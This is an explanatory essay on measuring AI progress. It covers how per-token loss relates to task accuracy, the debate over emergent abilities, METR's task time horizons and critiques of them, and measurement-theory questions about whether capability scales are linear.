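We can calculate how often a model should complete a task from its loss, if we make some strong assumptions. The argument comes from Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, and Fogelson and colleagues extended it. Suppose a question has exactly one right answer, T tokens long, and the model has a reducible loss of L on each of them. Since L = −ln(p), it gives each right token a probability of e^(−L). If errors on different tokens are independent, the probabilities multiply:

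accuracy = (e^(−L))^T = e^(−LT)

This table shows the results for a 100-token answer. The last column uses the estimate that halving the loss takes 90 times the compute.

| Reducible loss | Chance of each right token | Chance of a fully right answer | Compute, compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95% | 0.7% | |
| 0.04 | 96% | 1.8% | 4 times |
| 0.03 | 97% | 5% | 6 times |
| 0.02 | 98% | 14% | 14 times |
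| 0.01 | 99% | 37% | 90 times |

From each row to the next, the loss falls by 0.01 and the chance of getting each token right rises by about one percentage point. Each step multiplies the accuracy on full answers by 2.7, so that accuracy rises by only about 1 point in the first step but by 23 in the last. Someone who sees only the accuracy on full answers may think the model suddenly learned the task.

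The last step also takes far more compute than the first, so accuracy rises more gently when we plot it against compute. Successive tenfold increases in compute raise accuracy from 0.7% to 3%, 9%, 18%, 30%, 43% and 55%. The gains grow at first, then stay fairly steady, and shrink as accuracy approaches 100%.

When LT is small, the error rate is close to LT, so halving the error rate also takes about 90 times the compute, whether it falls from 10% to 5% or from 1% to 0.5%. Cutting it from 10% to 1% takes several million times the compute, unless training methods improve.

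Fogelson and colleagues use this to show that two developers can seem to be converging or drifting apart, depending on the measure. Suppose both start with an error rate of 10%, then one increases its compute tenfold every year and the other threefold. After five years, their error rates are 1.7% and 4.3%, so the slower developer's model makes 2.5 times as many errors, a difference of 2.6 percentage points. After twenty years, the difference is only about 0.3 points, but the slower developer's model makes 40 times as many errors. A customer who is happy with 99% accuracy will eventually see little difference between them. For someone running millions of tasks where each error is expensive, the relative gap matters, and it keeps growing.

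### Where the formula fails

Schaeffer and colleagues admit in a footnote that errors on different tokens aren't independent. For example, errors cluster in hard questions. Suppose a model has an average loss of 0.02 per token, but its loss is 0 on half the questions and 0.04 on the other half. It answers all of the easy questions and 1.8% of the hard ones correctly, so its accuracy is 51%, while the formula predicts 14% from the average loss.

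The formula assumes that the model picks each token at random according to its probabilities, but people often set models to pick the most likely one. If a model gives every right token a 60% chance, its chance of getting 100 in a row is almost zero under the formula. The same model will get all 100 right if it always picks the most likely token, because no wrong token can have a probability above 40%.

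Many tasks also have more than one acceptable answer, and a model that works through a problem at length can correct an early mistake. The formula can therefore show how a smooth fall in loss could produce a sharp rise in accuracy, but it can't reliably predict a real benchmark score.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described what they called emergent abilities, which smaller models lack and larger models have. On some tasks, scores stayed close to zero as models grew, then rose sharply at a certain size. Nobody could have predicted this by extending the smaller models' results. The finding worried people concerned with AI safety, because a dangerous ability might appear in the same way.

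Schaeffer and colleagues argued that the sudden jumps in ability came from how researchers scored the answers. They tested four GPT-3 models on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. When an answer counted only if every digit was right, the ability seemed to emerge suddenly. When they scored the same answers by how many digits would have to change to make them correct, the improvement was smooth.

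Small tests made the jumps look sharper. A model with a true accuracy of 0.7% will get nothing right on about half of 100-question tests, so it may seem to have no ability. When Schaeffer and colleagues used more questions, they found that even the smallest GPT-3 model did better than chance.

Schaeffer and colleagues also looked at BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks for language models. More than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules. One requires the answer to match exactly, and the other gives full marks if the option the model rates most probable is correct and nothing otherwise. For the LaMDA family of models, the jumps disappeared under the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the correct answer. They also made image-processing networks seem to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

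Like Felten's two graphs of chess ratings, these are different ways of showing the same results. But strict scoring is often the right choice, because a sum with three correct digits out of four is still wrong. A bank would care much more about the jump in fully correct answers than about the smooth rise in correct digits.

Other researchers replied that changing the scoring rule doesn't remove every jump. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, cites tasks where performance still jumps, such as modular arithmetic and translation into phonetic symbols. It also criticises the score that Schaeffer and colleagues used to detect emergence. Four models of increasing size with results of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would fall below the threshold for emergence, despite the jump at the end.

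*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) tested models at different points in training on two sets of multiple-choice exam questions. Performance began to improve only once the loss had fallen below a certain level. This held for accuracy and for two continuous measures, the Brier score and the probability the model gave the right option.

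Chance also affects what a model learns to do. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compares models that differ only in the random numbers used to start their training. On addition problems, the models' scores fell into two clusters. The clusters remained when the researchers replaced exact matching with a continuous measure, the model's highest loss on any token of the answer. The average score of such models could rise smoothly with size only because a larger share of them end up in the successful cluster.

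*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how neural networks work internally, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases of emergence but not all. This seems right. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that a jump in accuracy is weak evidence of a sudden change inside a model, but they didn't show that sudden changes never happen.

### How sudden steps can add up to a smooth curve

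The best evidence of sudden changes comes from *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which covers language models of five sizes, with ten training runs for each size. In one task, the model had to continue a sequence of numbers that had started to repeat. All the models in the two largest sizes learned to do this, but some of the smaller ones never did. Larger models learned it faster on average, though models of the same size learned it at quite different times.

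In the training run that Baherwani and colleagues plotted, the probability of the right number stayed close to zero for a long time, then jumped between two consecutive saved copies of the model. A probability can take any value between 0 and 1, so a strict scoring rule can't have created this jump.

Baherwani and colleagues traced the jump to the model's attention, the mechanism that controls which earlier tokens it uses when predicting the next one. At that point, parts of the network began to pick out the previous token and the number to copy. The researchers took these attention patterns from the version of the model saved just after the jump and inserted them into the version saved just before. The earlier version could then do most of what the later one could. The largest of these models had only 410 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), so abilities may arrive differently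 in today's much larger models.

These jumps can occur even when the overall loss changes smoothly. In another experiment, Baherwani and colleagues trained a small model to calculate 16 output bits from 16 random input bits, with each output depending on three of the inputs. The loss stayed flat for long periods and then dropped in steps. The step they examined closely came when the model learned the rule for one output bit.

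The steps are easy to see with only 16 rules, but ordinary text draws on far more skills. If a model had 10,000 skills to learn and each lowered its average loss by 0.0001, it could go from complete failure to perfect success at one of them without any visible change in the loss curve. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* takes its idea that programs learn common positions first from a theory of this kind about language models, in which many small steps add up to the power law for loss.

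### Predicting task scores from loss

Companies would like to use the loss of small, cheap models to predict how well a large one will do on particular tasks. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked how often this works by re-examining 46 tasks from an earlier study. On 18 of them (39%), performance improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the other 28, it jumped, fluctuated, showed no trend, rose and then fell, or got worse.

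The choice of text for measuring loss can also change the conclusion. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama, using a test of answering questions in conversation. RedPajama seemed to be the better training data when they measured loss on C4, but C4 seemed better when they measured loss on computer code. The models and their test scores were the same in both comparisons.

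Some of these failures may come from how the experiments were set up. On one set of yes-or-no questions, Lourie and colleagues found no trend among models with similar losses, but a clearer one among models with a wider range of losses. On a test of common sense, performance rose and fell in one study but improved cleanly in another. The two studies differed in details such as the number of answer choices.

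Loss is a better guide when models have the same training data. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that such models have similar abilities when their losses are equal, even if they differ in size, design or length of training. The relationship between loss and performance still varies by task, and performance on some tasks does not always improve as loss falls. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) notes that models trained on different data can perform differently even with the same compute.

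Averaging the loss also loses useful information, because it gives a token that decides the answer the same weight as any other. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that predicts a model's future scores from its past scores and its losses on individual tokens. Over 66 tasks, its predictions were off by 2.0 percentage points on average, compared with 3.6 for the usual method of fitting a logistic curve to the average loss. Task performance is therefore more predictable than it appears from the average loss alone, although this method needs scores from earlier in training and can't easily forecast an ability that hasn't begun to appear.

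### Loss and playing strength in AlphaZero

Board games provide a stricter test, because a solver can work out the correct result of a position and programs can play each other. Neumann and Gros tested whether loss followed a power law, as playing strength did. They generated Connect Four positions by playing random moves and had a perfect solver label each with its true result and best moves.

Loss was a poor guide to strength. The networks' loss in judging who was winning changed little with size, falling slightly before rising again. Their loss in suggesting moves fell with size, but even the largest networks stayed far from the minimum. The smallest networks had a higher loss in suggesting moves than if they had given every legal move the same probability, although their ratings improved steadily with size.

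The choice of positions may explain much of this. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* used positions from the programs' own games, and the larger networks judged the true result of these significantly better. Random moves often lead to positions that a good player would never reach, so skill at judging them may matter little in a real game.

A low average loss can still hide bad play. In Oware, players capture seeds from a board until few are left, so many games end in the same small set of positions. The larger networks judged these endings better than the smaller networks did, but judged the openings worse. In this invented example, 80% of the positions are endings:

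| | Loss on openings | Loss on endings | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller network | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Larger network | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.14 |

The larger network has less than half the smaller one's average loss, but it will probably lose most games between the two. Good judgement matters most in the opening, whereas a program can find the right move in a simple ending by searching through the few possibilities. In the real experiment, the largest network's average loss kept falling during training, while its loss on openings fell and then rose.

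Neumann and Gros previously suspected that the large Oware networks played badly because of how the program represented the board. They now think these networks forgot what they had learned about openings as they fitted more endings. This explanation is tentative, since removing the late positions from training did not solve the problem.

### Reading OpenAI's loss curve

Pachocki published the losses of 13 OpenAI models on code from the company's codebase that it had kept out of training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. A more recent model, with a loss of about 0.76, began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

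Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. This doesn't mean that the models' abilities are growing seven times as fast, or even that the company is getting closer to perfect prediction seven times as fast in relative terms. The relative rate depends on the irreducible loss. If it is 0.2, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 removed about a fifth of the reducible loss, which would take 5 times the compute under Chinchilla scaling. If it is 0.6, the same fall removed almost half, which would take about 70 times the compute.

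Pretraining loss also doesn't reflect what a model learns later through reinforcement learning, as Kaplan objected, though he considers it useful for forecasting how strong a model will be before that stage. In the figures from his post that oaoage reproduces, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly the same loss but score 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but also a lower score (137 against 149). A company barred from going below a fixed loss could still improve its models through reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warns might be the more dangerous route.

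Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when the loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70. At the recent rate, going from 0.76 to that range would take about five or six months, compared with roughly three years at the old rate. If the trend continues, the loss curve is good evidence of when models will reach that range. It is much weaker evidence of what they will be able to do then, because that part of the forecast relies on the abilities that appeared at earlier levels of loss, and models can gain a new skill without a visible change in the curve.

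## Measuring AI models by the length of tasks they complete

Most people can picture a job that takes a skilled programmer a day more easily than they can interpret a loss of 0.70. METR, the non-profit that assessed Anthropic's pace of research, rates AI models by the length of tasks they can complete. A model's 50% time horizon is how long humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The best models' horizons have grown exponentially since 2019, while the best scores on Epoch's capability index have risen in roughly straight lines.

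### How METR finds a time horizon

METR introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Humans and models attempt the same tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program checks the results. The humans are professionals with about five years' experience on average. METR takes the geometric mean of the times from their successful attempts, so if one expert needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. By early 2026 there were 228 tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no valid timings for 29% of them and used an expert's estimate instead.

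Each model attempts each task about six times. METR then fits a logistic curve to the model's results:

log-odds of success = a − b × log2(task length in minutes)

A larger a means a more capable model, and b is how quickly its success falls off as tasks get longer. The log-odds are zero at the 50% horizon, so the base-2 logarithm of the horizon is a/b. Jacob Hilton's *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* gives a = 4.13 and b = 0.70 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so a/b is 5.9 and the horizon is 2^5.9, or about 60 minutes. On the same curve, the model has an 80% chance of success (log-odds of 1.39) at about 15 minutes.

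This is the same formula used in item response theory. Exam designers infer a question's difficulty from who gets it right, but METR measures a task's difficulty by how long people take to complete it, so it can express a model's ability in minutes.

A model with a two-hour horizon may always succeed at some two-hour tasks and always fail at others, rather than having an even chance on each. GPT-5's horizon is 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take humans 90 minutes to 3 hours, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it always succeeds at about a third, always fails at another third and has mixed results on the rest. The horizon measures how long tasks take humans, not how long the model works. Models are usually several times faster than humans at the tasks they complete.

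### The latest horizons

In 2025 METR put the time horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that the longest horizon of any model had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* estimates that growth has sped up from threefold a year before 2024 to about tenfold a year now, which shortens the doubling time from 7.6 months to 3.6. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months.

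Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes. Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had a horizon of 719 minutes, or about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. The top of that interval is more than 12 times the bottom, a gap that would take over a year to close even if horizons doubled every four months.

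The interval is so wide because few of METR's tasks were still hard enough to show where the model begins to fail. Of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, METR (2026) had timed humans on only five and estimated the times for the rest. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements with much longer and more open-ended tasks.

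The fitted curve can also give a model a shorter horizon when its results improve. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, Gregory Lewis's critique of AI measurement, reports that if we edit the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeds at all the short tasks it failed, its horizon falls by about 25%. The added successes make the curve steeper, so it crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

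The growth rate of the horizons is better established than their lengths. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data while allowing for errors in the human times. Counting the humans' failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. If every task takes twice as long as METR estimates, every horizon doubles and the growth rate stays the same. The rate would change if the error grew with task length, for example because better experts attempted the harder tasks. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test this.

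### Why small error reductions lengthen tasks

A horizon can grow exponentially while a model's reliability improves only slightly. Fogelson and colleagues explain this with a task of n steps, all of which must succeed. If the model has a chance ε of making an error on each step, and the errors are independent,

chance of completing the task = (1 − ε)^n

Setting this to one half and solving for n gives

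n = ln(0.5)/ln(1 − ε) ≈ 0.69/ε

because ln(0.5) is about −0.69 and, when ε is small, ln(1 − ε) is close to −ε.

| Error rate per step | Steps done correctly | Length of task completed half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 7 steps |
| 1% | 99% | 69 steps |
| 0.5% | 99.5% | 138 steps |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 693 steps |

Cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.5% raises the share of steps done correctly by only half a percentage point, but doubles the length of task a model can complete, from 69 steps to 138. Raising that share from 99% to 99.9% multiplies the length by about ten, as does the much larger-looking rise from 90% to 99%.

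If the steps in a task are independent, doubling the horizon requires halving the error rate, which takes about 90 times as much compute on the Chinchilla estimate. If more compute were the only way to reduce errors, a doubling every seven months would need over 2,000 times as much compute every year, and no company has increased its compute nearly that fast. So either better training methods supplied much of the improvement or the steps aren't independent, for example because models correct some of their own mistakes.

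### Two models of the curve

Toby Ord, who prefers Bradley–Terry strength to Elo, applied the idea of independent steps to METR's results. He treats a long task as a sequence of short subtasks of equal difficulty, so an AI has the same chance of failing in each minute of the task, measured in human time. For a task of length t and a horizon of h,

chance of success = 0.5^(t/h)

The horizon is then a half-life. A model with a one-hour horizon has a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 25% chance of completing a two-hour task.

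Hilton proposed an alternative. A longer task has more subtasks, so it is also more likely to include a very hard one, and he assumes that the hardest subtask decides the outcome. He adapts the random-number contest that Jones used for Hex, with the task as the AI's opponent. If the task's number of draws is proportional to its length,

odds of success = h/t

The model's horizon is therefore its Bradley–Terry strength, and the task is an opponent whose strength is its length. This table compares the two formulas for a one-hour horizon.

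| Task length | Ord's constant failure rate | Hilton's Bradley–Terry model |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 84% | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 71% | 67% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 25% | 33% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 20% |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 11% |

The formulas nearly agree on short tasks, but at eight hours Hilton's gives the AI almost 30 times the chance that Ord's does.

Hilton's formula also predicts how steep METR's curves should be. If doubling a task's length halves the odds of success, the log-odds fall by 1 for each unit of the natural logarithm of task length. Hilton calculated this slope for 14 AI models from METR's data and got values between 0.71 and 1.13, with an average of 0.86. Ord's formula predicts a slope of about 1.4 at the 50% point and steeper slopes for longer tasks. Errors in measuring how long tasks take humans flatten a fitted curve, so Hilton's formula should produce fitted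 slopes a little below 1. Ord's curve would need much larger errors to flatten that far, so the slopes support Hilton's formula over Ord's.

He also expected different AI models to have similar slopes. Nguyen and Fithian found that giving every AI the same slope predicted held-out results better than METR's separate slopes on 11 of 12 measures.

Hilton points out that Ord's formula leaves out recovery from small errors, and that his own leaves out failures on subtasks other than the hardest. Ord replied that a more natural model would have the AI complete a series of subtasks of varying difficulty, one by one. He considers his constant failure rate a first approximation and expects something better to replace it.

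### One trend in two units

If a model's horizon is its Bradley–Terry strength, each doubling adds about 120 points to its equivalent Elo rating, so exponential growth in horizons is the same trend as linear growth in ratings. Doubling every seven months adds about 206 points a year, and doubling every four months adds about 361. Felten's chess programs gained 50 points a year, but a point on METR's tasks need not be equivalent to a point in chess.

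The first three horizons in this table follow from Hilton's fitted curves, which use METR's original tasks.

| Model | 50% horizon | Gain in minutes | Gain in rating points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2 seconds | | |
| GPT-4 | 5 minutes | 5 | 855 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes | 54 | 418 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 293 minutes | 233 | 276 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 719 minutes | 426 | 156 |

The gains in minutes grow from row to row, while the gains in rating points shrink, partly because the later releases are closer together. Opus 4.5 succeeds half the time on tasks of 293 minutes, and the last gain of 156 points means that Opus 4.6 should succeed on 71% of them.

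This conversion assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the relationship from the data, which improved the predictions. They found that difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rises. A small improvement in a model's success rate can therefore move its horizon across most of that range. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both multiply the horizon by ten. Equal steps in the logarithm of the horizon therefore correspond only roughly to equal steps in the odds of success.

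### Lewis on horizons and capability

Lewis compared each model's horizon with its raw score, the share of METR's tasks that it completes. He found that the horizon about doubled with every additional 6 percentage points, so it is roughly an exponential function of the raw score.

Suppose a test has 17 tasks. The first takes a human one second and each later task takes twice as long as the one before, so the last takes about 18 hours. A model that can do one more task than before gains 6 percentage points and doubles its horizon. But the straight line in raw scores depends on which tasks are in the test. If the 17 tasks instead took 1 hour, 2 hours and so on up to 17 hours, the raw scores would curve upwards too. A model that completed every task up to its horizon would pass one task with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon, four with Opus 4.5's and eleven with Opus 4.6's.

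Lewis accepts that the exponential is a real finding, because METR timed the humans independently, but he thinks it may reflect more about people than about AI. In his view, the time a person needs for a task grows exponentially with the gap between the task's difficulty and the person's ability. A question from a mathematics PhD exam might take him weeks with the textbooks, but he doubts that a student who answers it quickly is orders of magnitude more able. METR also found that its own engineers were about ten times as fast as its contractors at tasks that came up in maintaining METR's code. If Lewis is right, the logarithm of the horizon is a better measure of ability than the horizon itself, and ability has been rising roughly in a straight line.

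Lewis's main argument is that capability is not proportional to the horizon. If it were, Opus 4.6's lead of 426 minutes over Opus 4.5 would be a greater advance than all progress up to Opus 4.5, which totals only 293 minutes. He finds this absurd for a version upgrade.

He admits that the example may be unfair. Opus 4.6 was somewhat above the trend, and on the 80% horizon the step is only 40% as large as all earlier progress. At 318 minutes, the bottom of its confidence interval, it would barely be an advance. But the argument doesn't depend on one model, because anything that doubles every six months gains more in the latest seven months than in all the time before. Multiplying the horizon by a constant doesn't change this, since it scales every step by the same factor.

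We could still accept the conclusion and decide that our intuitions are mistaken. Lewis grants that we may judge ability on a logarithmic scale, much as we perceive loudness and brightness. His argument is therefore strong evidence that horizons don't match what people ordinarily mean by a large improvement in ability, but it can't show that the ordinary meaning is right.

He also suspects that the mix of tasks exaggerates the acceleration since 2024, as with the Epoch index. METR's shortest tasks are single actions, while many of the longer ones are chains of actions. Chains magnify small improvements, just as long answers do when every token must be right. Raw scores began to climb faster at around 25%, which is about the point where no single-action tasks are left.

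### What a longer horizon is worth

The best reply to Lewis is that employers pay for labour by the hour, so a model that can do tasks twice as long might be twice as useful, depending on the job. Fogelson and colleagues imagine two software engineers who use AI. One has to check the code after every few hours' worth of human work and wants it to be right at each check. The other wants to hand over the longest task possible. By Hilton's formula, success on four-hour tasks rises from 50% to 67% and then 80% as the horizon grows from 4 hours to 8 and then 16. Each doubling therefore helps the first engineer less than the one before, but still lets the second hand over tasks twice as long.

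Lewis grants that the horizon is a better measure of economic usefulness than of intelligence, but he thinks it is only loosely related to usefulness, even in programming. In 2025 and 2026, horizons rose from about one hour to five, while the measured effect of AI on software engineers in METR's studies went from −20% to +20%, though the later figure comes with many caveats.

METR warns against treating horizons as a measure of general capability. It bases task lengths on the time needed by someone new to a project, such as a freelancer, so an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can do an experienced employee's day of work. Its tasks also have clear instructions and automatic scoring, which most jobs lack, and models do substantially worse when METR judges their work as a whole. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but it expects horizons across all economically valuable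 tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. The November update included tasks that require more judgement. Newsroom America reports that when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful.

If these limitations reduced every horizon by the same factor, the doubling time would not change, just as it doesn't when the human times are wrong. But Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap between benchmarks and real work is growing. He compares estimated METR horizons with OpenAI's and Google's figures for the tasks their own staff give to AI. At 80% success, the METR estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. From June to October 2026, OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's graph predict. Naam derived the METR estimates from scores on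 Epoch's index, so some of the gap may come from the conversion. If the rest is real, the length of research task that AI can handle inside these companies is doubling more slowly than METR's graph shows.

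## What would justify treating a scale as linear

The same progress in chess or AI can look steady on one scale and explosive on another. To say which is right, we need a reason to treat one scale's steps as equal. The reason might be that the results add up as lengths do, that several independent instruments agree, or that the scale counts something people already care about, such as money.

### When ability and difficulty add up

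We can show that length is a quantity by laying two rods end to end and measuring the total. We have no similar way to combine the skill of two chess players. In 1964 the psychologist Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey published a method for such cases, called additive conjoint measurement, which the economist Gérard Debreu had found independently. It applies when two things together produce a result, such as a student's ability and a question's difficulty, and it uses only the order of the results.

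Suppose that three students have these chances of answering three questions:

| | Easy question | Medium question | Hard question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 50% | 33% | 20% |
| Ben | 75% | 60% | 43% |
| Cara | 90% | 82% | 69% |

Ben does better on the hard question than Ann does on the medium one (43% against 33%), so his advantage over her is larger than the step from medium to hard. Cara does better on the medium question than Ben does on the easy one (82% against 75%), so her advantage over him is larger than the step from easy to medium. If ability and difficulty simply add, Cara's advantage over Ann must be larger than the two steps combined. Cara should therefore do better on the hard question than Ann does on the easy one, and she does (69% against 50%).

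The table would have failed this test if Cara had only a 45% chance on the hard question. The students would still rank in the same order on every question, but no numbers for ability and difficulty would add up to totals in the same order as the percentages. Converting the percentages to log-odds wouldn't help, because it wouldn't change their order.

We can also use the method to compare distances. Suppose Ben did exactly as well on the hard question as Ann did on the medium one, and Cara did exactly as well on the hard question as Ben did on the medium one. Then Ben's lead over Ann would equal Cara's lead over Ben, because each would offset the same increase in difficulty. This conclusion wouldn't require us to assume a link function.

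But the order of the nine results in this table allows Cara's lead over Ben to be anything from just over half to almost twice Ben's lead over Ann. More students and questions would narrow the range. *Unique Finite Conjoint Measurement* studies when a finite table fixes the spacing completely.

The table's percentages follow the Rasch model, the simplest version of item response theory, in which every question has the same slope. Ben's odds are three times Ann's on every question, and Cara's are three times Ben's. If real answers followed this pattern, we could say that equal steps in ability on a Rasch scale have equal effects on every question. We could say the same about Elo ratings and opponents if real games followed the pattern, but they don't always. No link function can make the rating gaps add up in the example from Bertrand and colleagues, where the best player finishes second.

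Joel Michell's main objection to psychological measurement is that researchers assume this additive structure without testing it. They observe an order, since some people answer more questions correctly than others, and then report intervals that come from the statistical model. *Measurement Theory*, an online textbook, cites Michell among several critics who doubt that standard methods show mental attributes to be quantities. Researchers still disagree about whether a good fit to the Rasch model is enough to show that they are.

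In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, Gregory Lewis imagines AI researchers answering Michell by collecting benchmarks with nearly identical slopes until a Rasch model fits. The fit would prove little if they had chosen the benchmarks because they fitted. Even with better evidence, the scale would measure the log-odds of answering benchmark questions correctly, and ability at mathematics or coding could rise faster or slower than those log-odds.

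### Lord's stretched scale

A scale can also fit its data well and still have steps of arbitrary size. In *The 'ability' scale in item characteristic curve theory*, Lord (1975) found that harder questions tended to have steeper slopes in six sets of test results. He called this an "unpleasant situation" and removed it by transforming the ability scale.

Suppose the easy questions on a test have a slope of 1 and the hard ones a slope of 2. If we stretch the scale to twice its length where the hard questions lie, their slopes fall to 1. Strong students' measured gains also double, although each student's chance of answering each question correctly stays the same. The curves may no longer be exactly logistic, but they fit the answers equally well.

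Lewis found a similar pattern in Epoch's capability index, where harder benchmarks tend to have steeper slopes. Benchmarks from 2024 on are about 1.5 times as steep as older ones, so stretching the scale to even out the slopes would make recent gains about 1.5 times as large. The speed-up of 2024 would look even bigger, without any change in the scores.

Equal slopes don't show that a scale's steps are equal in ability. *Test Scaling and Value-Added Measurement* (2012) makes a similar objection to scales used to judge teachers by their students' progress. It argues that the properties that allow item response theory to produce a scale may not be the ones we want an achievement scale to represent, and that many of the resulting scales look implausible.

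### A test-score gap that grows or shrinks

Changing the size of a scale's steps can reverse a finding. Bond and Lang's *The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K–3* (2013) examined whether black children in the United States fall further behind white children in reading during their first years at school.

The paper starts with an invented test of three skills that children learn in order, worth one point each. Two black children score 0 and 2, and two white children score 1 and 2. A year later, every child has learned one more skill. The table gives the gap between the groups' averages in standard deviations.

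| How much each skill counts | Gap at first | Gap a year later |
|---|---|---|
| All three equally | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Only the first and third | 1.15 | 0 |
| Only the second | 0 | 1.15 |

Whether it makes sense to count every skill equally depends on the skills. Bond and Lang suggest a test where the first skill is reading and writing English, the second is reading and writing Latin, and the third is speaking Latin fluently. Few people would say these are worth the same.

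They then rescaled the scores from two real reading tests without changing their order. The tests were the PIAT, from a long-running family survey, and the one used in the ECLS-K, a national study of children who started kindergarten in 1998. One rescaling made the gap grow as little as possible, and another made it grow as much as possible. A third made early scores predict other test results as well as possible.

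| Test and scale | Gap in kindergarten | Gap in third grade | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIAT, original | 0.25 | 0.61 | +0.36 |
| PIAT, least growth | 0.24 | 0.06 | −0.18 |
| PIAT, most growth | 0.05 | 0.63 | +0.58 |
| PIAT, best prediction | 0.24 | 0.19 | −0.05 |
| ECLS-K, original | 0.40 | 0.75 | +0.35 |
| ECLS-K, least growth | 0.46 | 0.51 | +0.05 |
| ECLS-K, most growth | 0.11 | 0.75 | +0.64 |
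| ECLS-K, best prediction | 0.47 | 0.73 | +0.26 |

On the original PIAT scale the gap more than doubles, while on another scale it nearly disappears. The extreme scales are odd, because they treat many different scores as almost equal and then jump. But the PIAT itself has a similar threshold, since children must pass a word-recognition test before they can take the comprehension test. The prediction scales are harder to dismiss, and they give different results on whether the gap grows. The PIAT result is the less certain of the two, because about 18% of third-graders scored above every kindergartner, in a range where there are no kindergarten scores to set the scale.

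Some findings don't depend on the scale. On all four ECLS-K scales, a few measures of family background accounted for the whole gap at the start of kindergarten. Bond and Lang also quote a 1966 warning by Thorndike, a leading figure in educational testing, that unequal steps do little harm in rough studies of how variables are related but matter much more for changes in scores. Claims about the speed of AI progress are about changes in scores, and claims that it is accelerating compare one change with another.

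### The example of the thermometer

Thermometers are an encouraging precedent, because people built useful ones before anyone had a good theory of temperature. Lewis, who recommends Hasok Chang's history *Inventing Temperature*, points out that early thermometers had some of the same faults as benchmarks. Mercury freezes in extreme cold and alcohol boils at high temperatures, so each works only within a limited range. Neither liquid expands perfectly evenly, so two thermometers that match at the freezing and boiling points of water can give different readings in between. Scientists gradually improved the instruments and the theory together.

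Agreement between instruments is evidence that they measure the same thing, but it can't show that the steps on their scale are equal, because if two thermometers always show the same number, the logarithms of their readings also agree. Physicists eventually used thermodynamics to define temperature in a way that doesn't depend on any particular substance. A perfectly efficient heat engine running between 400 and 300 kelvins takes in four units of heat for every three it gives off, whatever its working fluid.

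Even a linear temperature scale doesn't suit every purpose. A commenter on Lewis's post observes that cooling something by one degree is far harder near absolute zero than at room temperature, so someone building quantum computers might prefer a logarithmic scale.

Measures of chess skill show some of this agreement, since Regan's scaled error falls in nearly a straight line as ratings rise. In Go, the same player's progress can be steady when measured in handicap stones but not in Elo, or the reverse. AI measures differ much more than mercury and alcohol thermometers do, with one rising in a straight line where another rises exponentially. AI also has few fixed points like the freezing and boiling points of water. People design new benchmarks to tell current models apart, so the instruments change along with what they measure.

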